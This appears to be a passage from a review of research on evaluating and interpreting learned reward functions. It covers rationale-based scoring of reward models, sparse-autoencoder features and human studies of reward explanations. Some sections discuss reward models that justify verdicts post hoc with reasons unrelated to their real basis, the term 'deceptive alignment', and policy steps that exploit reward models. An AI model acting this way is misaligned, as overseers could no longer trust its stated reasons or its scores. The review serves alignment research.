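In one comparison, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for Tips, a game to play in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred answer B and made four points: A left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3 gave three of the four points and scored 75%, while o3-mini scored 0%. The smaller model cited B's emoji, clear labels and heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but never checked the length of A's.

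Across 1,000 comparisons, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a system that behaves well to hide different goals. But o3-mini seems to have relied on superficial cues and reported them openly, and nothing in their results suggests that it was hiding anything.

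The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4. The score is not as bad as it seems, because the measure gives no credit for good reasons that the experts didn't mention, and five reasons can't cover a seven-point checklist. To judge how low 0.4 is, we would need to know how one expert's reasons score against another's.

The measure is fairly stable. Using a stronger language model, DeepSeek-R1, for the matching gave nearly identical scores (R² = 0.983). The models also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators (rank correlation of 0.85). The researchers inspected 93 of GPT-5's checklists by hand and found them accurate. However, GPT-5 was also one of the stronger models on the test, and it may have had an advantage on checklists it had worded.

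### Do better reasons predict better policies?

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use a stricter measure, the *F-Score*. Label accuracy, L, is the usual pairwise accuracy. Spurious correctness, S, is the share of correct verdicts that come with the wrong reasons. The F-Score is the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasons are right, so

F = L × (1 − S).

Google's Gemini 3 Pro checks the reward model's reasons by picking out the decisive points in a reference explanation and judging whether the reward model's explanation identifies them.

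On the HelpSteer3 dataset of human preferences, two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same label accuracy, 74.7% and 74.1%. But 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were based on the wrong reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's, so their F-Scores were 30.6 and 44.5. Lai and colleagues then trained the same language model with each. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but the language model improved with Qwen3-14B and got much worse with RRM-32B.

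They then correlated the two measures with the trained policies' average performance across eight tests. They don't say how many reward models they included. The HelpSteer3 figures are consistent with seven: three versions each of an 8-billion- and a 14-billion-parameter model, plus RRM-32B, if RRM-32B's policy averaged about 54.8 points. The table also gives the correlations without RRM-32B, calculated from the published scores.

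| Test data | Label accuracy, as reported | F-Score, as reported | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | F-Score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The F-Score is still the better predictor without RRM-32B, but most of its lead on HelpSteer3 disappears. The gap between 0.366 and 0.947 therefore depends largely on one reward model that had good accuracy but bad results. Label accuracy did fail in that case, and a developer would have wanted to know, but this doesn't establish that the F-Score predicts policy performance this well in general.

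The other six reward models are also closely related. The best policy of each size was trained with a reward model that Lai and colleagues had trained to give both the right verdict and the right reasons. That training may have improved more than the reasons. Training the 14-billion-parameter model on verdicts alone lowered its F-Score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5 to 40.1, but the policy trained with it scored slightly higher, 59.4 rather than 59.1.

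### Judging one criterion at a time

A reward model could choose a winner first and then write reasons to support its choice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, designed a training method to discourage this. Their reward model writes a list of criteria, decides which answer is better on each one or declares a tie, and then gives an overall verdict. A separate checker judges each criterion without seeing the others or the overall verdict. The reward model earns reward for the right verdict and for agreeing with the checker, so if it marks the answer it chose as better on every criterion, it loses reward wherever the checker disagrees.

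They tested the result on HelpSteer3 against criteria and judgements derived from human feedback.

| Training | Correct verdicts (%) | Criteria consistent with people's (%) | Correct judgements on matching criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| Full method | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

The full method also uses reference criteria during training. Without the checker, 75.6% of its verdicts were still correct, but only 56.5% of its judgements on matching criteria were, so most of the gain in the last column came from the checker.

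Chen and colleagues then used several reward models to choose training data for the same language model. When they used their own reward model, the trained language model averaged 48.8 on two tests of general helpfulness, compared with 47.1 when they used a Skywork model that gives only a number. Written reasons may help, but a reward model can be nearly as useful for training without them.

### Did the written reasons produce the verdict?

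All these methods check whether an explanation is good, but a good explanation may not be faithful (it may not describe what the model computed). A reward model might choose an answer because it is longer, then write the reasons an expert would have given.

The training results give reason to suspect that reward models don't score answers for the right reasons. In the table above, training on verdicts alone improved the verdicts but worsened the judgements behind them. If the verdicts had depended on those judgements, we would expect both to get worse. Lai and colleagues found the same pattern in their 14-billion-parameter model, but not in the smaller one trained on the same data. Wang and colleagues found that the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% after such training.

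When the model was rewarded only for its reasons, it gave verdicts that contradicted them. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a model's verdict can differ from what its reasons support. The proposed solution is to multiply the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict, so that the model needs both. This makes sense as a training method, but a model could still learn to produce the two separately, without basing the verdict on the reasons.

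There is some evidence, however, that learning to give better reasons improves a model's verdicts. Compared with training on verdicts alone, Wang and colleagues' method raised the average on RM-Bench from 84.9% to 87.1%, and on JudgeBench, a test of difficult reasoning, from 75.7% to 82.0%. A policy trained with the resulting reward model also scored 69 instead of 62 on creative writing. But human explanations contain information that a label doesn't, such as where an error is, and a model could learn from this information without using its written reasons to decide. A more direct test would be to edit the reasons before the model gives its verdict and see whether the verdict changes.

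### Who checks the checker?

The other weakness is that a language model, Gemini, judges whether the reasons are right. Lai and colleagues had people repeat Gemini's task for 53 of Qwen3-14B's explanations. Measured against the human decisions, Gemini's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.90 out of 1. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small and comes from one reward model, and the comparison tests only whether Gemini can match an explanation to a reference.

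The references are a bigger problem. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged human reviewers' comments. The other two datasets had no comments, so Gemini was told which answer had won and asked to explain why. Those references justify a known verdict, which is what the F-Score is supposed to detect in other models.

Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on all three datasets, between 1.6% and 5.6%, when it checked its own explanations against references it had written. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict may have several valid justifications, but argue that this matters little in practice because advanced models rarely fail the check, which suggests that the decisive reasons are fairly objective. The reasoning version of GPT-5, which comes from a different company, also had low rates, between 3.4% and 11.7%. But strong language models may also agree because they tend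 to give the same kinds of explanation. A better test would have people write the references and judge explanations from several models, including Gemini, without knowing which model wrote them.

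## What can be seen by looking inside a learned reward function?

A developer can run every test described so far without learning what a reward function responds to. Researchers use interpretability methods to try to find this out, but in reinforcement learning they have mostly applied them to policies instead of reward functions.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that rewards deserve the same attention, because a goal may be simpler than the means to it. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. A visitor in an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn a friend will make on the drive to the airport, but can predict that the drive will end there. Michaud and colleagues expect policies to become much harder to understand as agents improve, while the complexity of human goals grows slowly or not at all.

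This is plausible for goals, but a learned reward only approximates a goal, and it is usually stored in a neural network. A reward model for text can have billions of parameters, like the policy it trains, so it may be no easier to interpret. Michaud and colleagues also accept that human goals are too complicated to write by hand, and that people still need to study policies to catch faults caused by imperfect training.

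### Which pixels the reward depends on

Michaud and colleagues tried three methods on rewards that take images as input.

- *Gradient saliency* calculates how much the reward would change if each pixel changed slightly.
- *Occlusion maps* blur one region of the image at a time and record the change in the reward. They suit large images, where the relevant objects cover many pixels.
- *Hand-made inputs* are images that the environment may never produce, which a researcher builds to test a guess about the reward.

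Saliency and occlusion maps are quick ways to form a guess. Hand-made inputs take longer, but they can confirm it.

The first task was set in a small grid, where an agent got a reward of 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The goal appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict the true reward on an expert's moves, so the data contained no human error. The network's input was one image from before each move and one from after it.

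The true rule depends on where the goal was before the move, because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it. But the saliency maps showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a different rule, which gives a reward of 1 when no goal is visible and 0 when one is.

| Hand-made input | True reward | Learned reward |
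|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent covering one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many extra goals | 1 | Negative |

These results confirm that the network had not learned to recognize when the agent reached the goal. More test data from the original task wouldn't have revealed this, because in that task the goal disappears only when the agent covers it.

The wrong rule did little harm in a new version of the task with goals in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative otherwise, so reaching a goal still scored higher than missing it. Policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. The rule would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed the goals, because the agent would then have a reason to go to that object.

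The researchers also trained reward functions on two Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the occlusion maps showed that the reward depended mostly on the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended mostly on the score display. Seaquest updates the displayed score as soon as the player earns a point, so the network only had to detect a change in the digits. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this to work.

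When Michaud and colleagues removed the score display, the Breakout reward gave the same values as before, but the Seaquest reward became very noisy. They then trained policies with and without the display.

| Game | Score display | Return after training on true reward | Return after training on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
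| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

They conclude that a reward's values can change completely while the policy it trains stays about as good. The grid experiment supports this better than the games do. In the games, removing the display also lowered the returns of policies trained on the true reward, whose values don't depend on the display, so something other than the reward must have contributed to the drop. Still, the results show that a change in a reward's values is a poor guide to the effect on training. Returns fell by 24% for policies trained on the noisy Seaquest reward and by 37% for those trained on the unchanged Breakout reward.

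These methods treat every change in the output as equally important, although a small change can matter more than a large, harmless one, as with the numerical distances in the second section. Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the methods highlight many differences that don't matter. They also warn that the methods may miss real problems and give developers a false sense of security.

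### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Potential shaping changes a reward's values but not its ranking of policies. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) therefore searches all the shaped versions of a learned reward for the one that is easiest to read, then plots it.

If r is the learned reward and J is a cost that is low for readable rewards, the problem is to find the potential Φ that minimises

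J(r'), where r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Φ is a table in small environments and a neural network in larger ones, and it is improved by gradient descent. The method only needs to query r, so it works however r was learned.

One cost, *sparsity*, is the average of |r'| or of log(1 + |r'|), which favours rewards that are close to zero on most steps. The other, *smoothness*, applies the same formulas to the difference between the rewards of consecutive steps, so that a reader can follow the trend over time.

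The table applies the sparsity cost to the office building example from the first section. It gives the version with the lowest average |r'| when all five steps are weighted equally and finished deliveries have a potential of 0.

| Step | True R | Shaped | Lowest-cost version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall → stairs | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Stairs → hall | 0 | −8.2 | −1.27 |
| Stairs → desk | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Hall → locker | 6 | 4 | 0 |
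| Hall → bin | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Sum of absolute values | 16 | 21.2 | 10.6 |

The search gives the last column whether it starts from the true reward or the shaped one. This version is easier to read than the shaped reward. The locker is the baseline, the desk earns a bonus and the bin earns a penalty. But it isn't the reward the designer wrote, and it has more non-zero values. No single formula captures what makes a reward readable, so Jenner and Gleave suggest using several cost functions and showing the user all the results.

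In one test on a 10 × 10 grid, simple hand-written rewards were disguised with shaping, some of it random. The method recovered a reward close to the original in each case.

The method worked less well on rewards learned from simulated human data. In the grid, rewards learned from comparisons stayed very noisy, and those learned by AIRL were even further from the true reward. The method did better in mountain car, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. There the researchers plotted rewards along an expert's runs, and the method made the learned rewards clearly simpler, though still noisy. The improvement was largest when the simulated person's preferences came from a shaped reward, as real people's might if they gave credit for progress.

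Simplifying shaped copies of the true mountain car reward left little noise, so Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise in the learned rewards reflects real errors. A developer who sees it can rule out shaping as the explanation, which wasn't possible with the saliency maps. But the plots don't show how much the errors would affect a policy. The simplified reward may also be easier or harder to train on than the original, even though both have the same best policies. Jenner and Gleave judged readability by looking at the plots, so it remains unclear whether the method helps people find faults.

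### Scoring every one-word answer

Jenner and Gleave could plot every step in a small grid, but a language model can give too many answers to list. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every answer that is one token long. They used ten public reward models to score each token in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

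They had also looked at which words trained language models were most likely to produce, but common words such as "The" and "A" came up too often. In this case, at least, the reward was easier to interpret than the policy.

The reward models had all done well on RewardBench, yet their rankings differed a lot. Two came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to "LOVE", other forms of "love", and "felicity", while the Llama model preferred "freedom". The Gemma model's lowest scores went mainly to violent words and slurs, and the Llama model's went mainly to fragments of computer code. This suggests that the Gemma model had learned more about avoiding harm and the Llama model more about being helpful.

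Both models also gave very low scores to some words for groups of people. In the Llama model, "homosexuals" scored lower than every other token except one fragment of code. Many thousands of meaningless fragments scored higher, though they are also odd answers to the question. Christian and colleagues think the low-scoring words for groups appear disproportionately often in the rejected answers in the training data.

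More common words also tended to get higher scores. After controlling for whether a word was positive or negative, this effect was significant in five of the ten models for "greatest thing", two for "best thing" and eight for "worst thing". "Greatest" and "best" mean almost the same here, so the effect seems to depend a good deal on the wording of the question.

This method always finds the highest and lowest scores among one-token answers. But developers train reward models on full responses, so the score for a single token may be a poor guide to how the model scores a paragraph. EPIC has a similar problem when it scores impossible steps. Christian and colleagues also ran an automatic search for high- and low-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but such a search can miss the highest and lowest scores.

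### What reward models inherit from language models

The "love" and "freedom" results could be specific to two models and one question. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It used a list of words that psychologists associate with *agency* (such as "success" and "skills") or *communion* (such as "love" and "friends").

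For positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. For negative questions, the pattern reversed. Both families scored communion words highly, but to different degrees. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

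The researchers then looked for the same difference in the language models underneath. If p and q are the probabilities that two language models give to a word, then log q − log p acts as a hidden reward that would turn the first model into the second. Used directly, this formula gives huge values to junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

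Suppose a word's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, while a junk token's rises from one in a billion to one in a million. The unweighted difference in log probability is 0.7 for the word and 6.9 for the junk token. With the weighting, the word scores 0.21 and the junk token scores almost zero.

Out of about 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score for the change from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting token. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models that the researchers compared. The pretrained versions, before any instruction tuning, also differed on agency and communion.

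To check that the starting model was the cause, they trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on the same comparisons with the same settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. It took about 100,000 comparisons to mostly remove the gap. But a reward model built on Qwen, another family of language models, still differed from both after 100,000.

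This is strong evidence that reward models inherit some of their preferences from the starting model. Few of the comparisons in a typical dataset are likely to bear on whether love is better than freedom. As with the demonstrations in the second section, the data don't determine the answer, so the starting model can. A benchmark that doesn't test such values won't detect these inherited preferences.

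The study compares reward models with each other, so the results don't show which starting model is closer to what people want. Christian and colleagues say the bias would carry over to language models trained on these rewards. This is likely, but they infer it from the top-scoring words and don't measure it in those models.

### Breaking a score into features

Scoring words treats the reward model as a black box. Seeing how the model arrives at a score requires looking at its *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A standard reward model multiplies each number in its final list, x, by the matching weight in another list, w, and adds up the results to get the reward, w · x. The numbers in x are hard to interpret because each one usually helps represent many unrelated things.

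A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites the activations in a more readable form. It uses many more numbers, called *features*, but allows only a few to be active at once:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first line calculates a strength for each feature, keeps the K largest and sets the others to zero. The second calculates x̂, an approximation of x. Each active feature adds a fixed direction, dᵢ, multiplied by its strength, zᵢ, and b is a constant that training also adjusts. Training minimises the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖².

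Many of the SAE's features correspond to something recognisable, such as an apology or a web address, even though researchers don't specify their meanings in advance. This happens because the SAE has to describe each text with only a few features. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or by asking a language model to do so.

If the SAE reads the final layer, the reward splits into parts:

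w · x = w · b + Σ zᵢ(w · dᵢ) + w · (x − x̂)

If an apology feature has a strength of 3 and w · dᵢ is −0.5, the apology lowers the reward by 1.5. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, calculates w · dᵢ for each feature. The last term is the part of the reward that the features do not explain. *IR³* (2026) tries to keep this term small by weighting errors in the direction of w more heavily during training.

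This sum doesn't work for an SAE on an earlier layer, because the later layers can combine features in complicated ways. Researchers instead use *ablation*, in which they set a feature to zero, run the rest of the model and see how the reward changes.

### An early study of a preference model

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann studied a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on the Anthropic-HH comparisons. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), each with about 32,000 features, on six of its layers. They used a quick approximation to pick out the 300 features that seemed to affect the reward most, then ablated these one at a time.

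Many of the features the researchers chose to examine were superficial. Web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the reward, while thanking the user or telling them they were right raised it. Ablating the "I don't know" feature raised the reward of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. The researchers used these findings to write new answers, and found that adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its reward.

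These experiments show that the features affect the reward and don't just occur alongside high or low scores. But the features don't fully explain the reward, since ablating them usually removed only part of the effect of adding or changing a phrase. For web addresses, even ablating the top five features left some of the effect. The SAEs also worked worse on later layers, and the features for famous names and films didn't lead to any successful new answers.

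A reader asked whether the SAEs were needed, since developers already read high-scoring answers, guess why they scored well, and edit the text to test the guess. Riggs replied that an edit often changes several things, such as length and punctuation, and that the features can show which of them mattered. This is reasonable, but the study didn't compare the two approaches.

Another reader counted strings in the training data. In 940 pairs, only the rejected answer contained "https://", and in 199, only the preferred answer did. A reward model could therefore have learned from the data to give lower scores to answers with web addresses, and someone could have suspected this from the count alone, without an SAE. But preferring the answer without a web address would be wrong for the other 17% of those pairs, and the study doesn't show how the model handled them.

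### Safety features and mislabelled data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use features to find the training examples that teach a reward model about safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on a layer three quarters of the way through each. If hᵢ⁺ is the total strength of feature i in the preferred answers and hᵢ⁻ is its total strength in the rejected ones, its score is

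sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C),

where C is the average total strength of a feature. This constant keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the highest rating.

To test these features, they scored each comparison by how much more "safe" its preferred answer looked than its rejected one. They then reversed the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons and trained a new reward model on the altered data. The table gives RewardBench scores for the larger model, which were 94.9 for safety and 89.1 for chat before the labels were reversed.

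| How labels to reverse were chosen | Safety, 0.5% reversed | Safety, 5% reversed | Chat, 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 94.7 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the difference in reward | 93.2 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By safety features | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Reversing about 500 labels lowered the safety score by 8 points, but even 5,000 reversals didn't harm the chat score. This is good evidence that the features pick out examples that matter specifically for safety.

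Using them to improve a reward model worked less well. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest scores raised safety from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger model and from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller one. These gains are small, and removing more data didn't increase them.

The experiments also don't show that the reward model uses these features to calculate its reward, because Shi and colleagues selected them by comparing answers and didn't ablate them. Their top feature was at least 3.9 times as strong in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones (a score of 0.59), although GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Someone who read only that description would probably have expected the feature to count against an answer. The feature may respond to the topic of harm, which a good refusal often mentions.

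### Building the features into the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the unexplained part of the reward by making the features part of the model. Their design, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama model, adds an SAE's encoder and calculates the reward directly from the features:

r = Σ wᵢzᵢ

They train the SAE on ordinary text and freeze it, then train the weights wᵢ and the layers below the SAE on about 80,000 comparisons.

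GPT-4o described one feature with a positive weight as calculations and programming, and another as ethical considerations. Features with negative weights included offensive language and harmful advice. The descriptions don't always fit well. One of the three example texts for the "ethical" feature is an offer to answer further questions.

Zhang and colleagues then multiplied the weight of a safety feature by a constant. Rewards rose for good answers to safety questions and barely changed for other answers. Under the formula, changing wᵢ can affect an answer's reward only if the feature is active in that answer, so the experiment mainly shows that this feature is active in the right places. They measured only the rewards, not whether the reward model ranked answers better afterwards.

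The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an older Skywork model and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. The best model in Malik and colleagues' results scored higher, but a reward model with readable parts can evidently compete with many ordinary ones of similar size. When the researchers started the SAE's encoder from random values, the score fell to 68.4.

In SARM, the reward is exactly the sum of the features, which makes it easier to audit than a reward model with an SAE added afterwards. But with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the settings allow 192 of 65,536 features to be active in each answer, so a reader who looks at only the top few may miss most of the score. The frozen SAE also learned its features before reward training changed the layers below it, so some may have become less distinct.

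### What a feature really tracks

Other researchers use features to correct reward models. *SteerRM* (2026) creates pairs of answers that differ in format or style, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses those features when the model scores new answers, without any retraining. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) applies a similar method to reward models that score steps of reasoning. It looks for features whose strength differs between normal steps and steps that exploit the reward model, then removes the influence of those features on the score.

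Such corrections depend on knowing what a feature tracks, which is easy to get wrong. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes SAEs trained on a language model's activations, recorded while it wrote solutions with high or low rewards. The features seemed to separate good reasoning from bad, but they largely tracked whether the model had produced a complete answer. A method that used only word frequencies ranked a random good solution above a random bad one 75% to 83% of the time, and one that used only structural cues did so 70% of the time. An SAE trained without using the reward didn't separate the two groups at all.

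*BiasReducer* (2026) deals with this by fixing the meaning of some features in advance. Its SAE is trained on the difference between the activations for the preferred and rejected answers, and training ties one feature to the difference in length. Rewriting answers to make them longer or shorter then shows which direction of the feature means "longer". This gives a much better reason to trust the label than reading a few examples. But it works only for attributes specified in advance, such as length, flattery or confidence, and the main attraction of an SAE was that it might find attributes nobody had thought of.

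## How can we tell whether an explanation of a reward function is any good?

An explanation of a reward function can be as wrong as the reward function itself. GPT-4o's description of one safety feature seemed to point the wrong way, and saliency maps can highlight differences that do no harm. Explanations therefore need tests of their own, and researchers have used at least four standards:

- *Faithfulness*: the explanation describes what the function really computes, so a reader can predict its values on new inputs.
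- *Usefulness*: a person who reads it understands the reward better, or does a task better.
- *Low mental effort*: the person can take it in without too much work.
- *Finding flaws*: someone who uses it discovers a defect that the tester knows is there.

An explanation can do well on some of these and fail on others. In the office building, arriving at the desk, locker, bin and stairs earns 10, 6, 0 and 0. Listing all four values is completely faithful. A summary that is easier to read gives the desk and locker about 8 each and the other places 0, and no other division into two groups has a smaller average squared error. Swapping the desk and locker rewards sends the parcel to the wrong place but leaves this summary unchanged. An owner could read the summary with little effort, predict most rewards fairly well and never notice the swap.

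### Explaining a linear reward to people

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) planned to compare six ways to explain linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features.

| Technique | What the person sees |
|---|---|
| Direct reward | Every feature and its weight |
| Feature subset | Only some of the features, such as the most important |
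| Abstraction | Features combined into broader concepts |
| Demonstrations | The best and worst courses of action |
| Policy summary | What the agent does where a wrong choice costs most |
| Reward decomposition | How much each feature contributes to the value of an action |

Researchers expected people to learn more from a reward function's features and weights when the task was simple, and more from the agent's behaviour when the task was complex.

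They also proposed four tests of understanding. A person describes in their own words how the robot decides, picks out the relevant features from a list and weights them, chooses the best of several trajectories, or demonstrates the best behaviour. Later experiments used a simpler version of the feature test, *feature ranking*, which compares the person's ordering of the features with the true one:

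FR = (pairs ordered the same way in both) / (all distinct orderings of pairs in either)

For *best demonstration*, the score is

BD = 1 − (best return − person's return) / (best return − worst return).

Suppose an owner ranks the locker above the desk and the desk above the bin. She gets two of the three pairs right. Her list of pairs and the correct list contain four distinct orderings between them, so her FR is 2/4 = 0.5. She would demonstrate the locker route, which has a return of 6 when the best is 9 and the worst is 0, so her best demonstration (BD) score is 0.67. An owner who swaps the locker and the bin instead also has an FR of 0.5, but her BD is 1 because she still goes to the desk. Best demonstration has the same limitation as the rollout method, since it tests only what the person thinks is best.

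Sanneman and Shah ran human-subject experiments on reward explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Rewards with more features increased people's workload and lowered their understanding. Showing people the reward directly was effective regardless of the number of features, though the researchers had predicted otherwise for complex rewards. But giving people full or nearly full information also increased their workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than anything except showing the reward directly, and workload was lower with them when rewards were complex.

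These findings favour the direct reward for anyone who has time to study it, but it is an option only when its features mean something to the reader and there aren't too many of them. Even SARM, the reward model with built-in features, can use 192 features for one answer.

A person who knows a reward function's weights may still be unable to predict the agent's behaviour. In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) analysed how scores on four measures of agreement between a person's reward function and an agent's varied together. She found two components, one for features and weights and another for the resulting policies. A study that measures only one could therefore miss a failure in the other.

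### Measuring the trade-off

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, looked for a way to predict understanding and workload from the explanation alone. They generated abstractions with the *information bottleneck*, a method that keeps what matters about an input and discards the rest. If X is a place, Y is its reward and Z is the group to which the explanation assigns it, the method maximises

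I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z).

I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. I(X; Z) is the *complexity* of the explanation, and β sets the penalty for each bit of complexity. The researchers also measured *distortion*, the mean squared error of the best guess at the reward from the group alone. The numbers for the four places in the office building, weighted equally, are as follows.

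| Explanation | Complexity (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Every place is worth 4 | 0 | 18 |
| Desk and bin 5, locker and stairs 3 | 1 | 17 |
| Desk and locker 8, bin and stairs 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All four values | 2 | 0 |

A badly chosen grouping costs the reader as much as a good one and conveys almost nothing.

Participants saw heat maps that divided either a 5 × 5 grid or a chart of colours into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares or colours by reward and others by something irrelevant, such as the column, so that distortion could vary while complexity stayed the same. Participants then ranked features, chose a route that would collect the most reward and filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Fifty-one people took the grid survey and 47 took the colour survey. After exclusions, 45 remained in each.

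| Reward | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random values | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, values falling with distance from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, with jumps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

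When the researchers pooled the two rewards in each survey and allowed for differences between individuals, complexity did significantly predict workload in both.

The correlation of −0.97 is less impressive than it looks because people ranked features after seeing a map of their values, so a map with the wrong values was bound to produce wrong rankings. Best demonstration failed in the colour survey, where participants had to read the values off one chart and apply them in another grid. Sanneman and colleagues think this extra step may have hidden the benefit of a better explanation. They also note that some people found the best route by guessing. Evidently, the way an explanation is drawn can affect its usefulness even when the content is the same.

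Explanations with less information aren't always easier to use. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game, along with saliency maps, bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected, both, or neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

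### Predicting rewards from counterfactuals

Studies with people are slow and can't compare thousands of explanations, so *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) uses a neural network in place of people.

Each of their explanations shows two short courses of action that start from the same state, and the average reward per step for each. For example, a car gets +4 for driving straight and +2 for swerving towards the other lane. A user might guess that the reward function penalises swerving, or that it penalises being close to the other lane, but this pair alone doesn't show which is correct.

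Wehner and colleagues took six criteria for a good counterfactual from earlier research on explanation. They scaled each from 0 to 1 and used the weighted sum as a quality score. They tried 30 random sets of weights, and the last column gives the set that produced the most informative explanations.

| Criterion | What it favours | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward between the two courses | 0.98 |
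| Proximity | Similar states and actions in both | 0.98 |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and directions of change unlike those in earlier explanations | 0.58 |
| State importance | A starting state where the policy strongly prefers some actions | 0.53 |
| Realisticness | An alternative with a high reward, which a trained policy would be more likely to follow | 0.30 |
| Sparsity | Short courses of action | 0.85 |

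Validity and proximity trade off against each other, since similar behaviour usually earns similar reward. A pair that does well on both isolates a small change in behaviour that has a large effect on reward.

The search for such pairs adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It tries every state in an original run as a starting point and builds an alternative run from there, one action at a time.

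1. Select a partly explored course of action, balancing those that have scored well against those it has hardly tried.
2. Extend it by one action. Stopping is always one of the options.
3. Complete it with random actions and calculate the quality score.
4. Use the score to update the estimates for all the choices that led there.

After ten rounds, the search commits to the action with the highest estimate and starts again from the next state. It finally returns the best pair found from any starting point. To save time, it ignores actions that the trained policy would take no more than 0.3% of the time. But a different policy trained on the same reward might take those actions, and the explanations would never show the reward for them.

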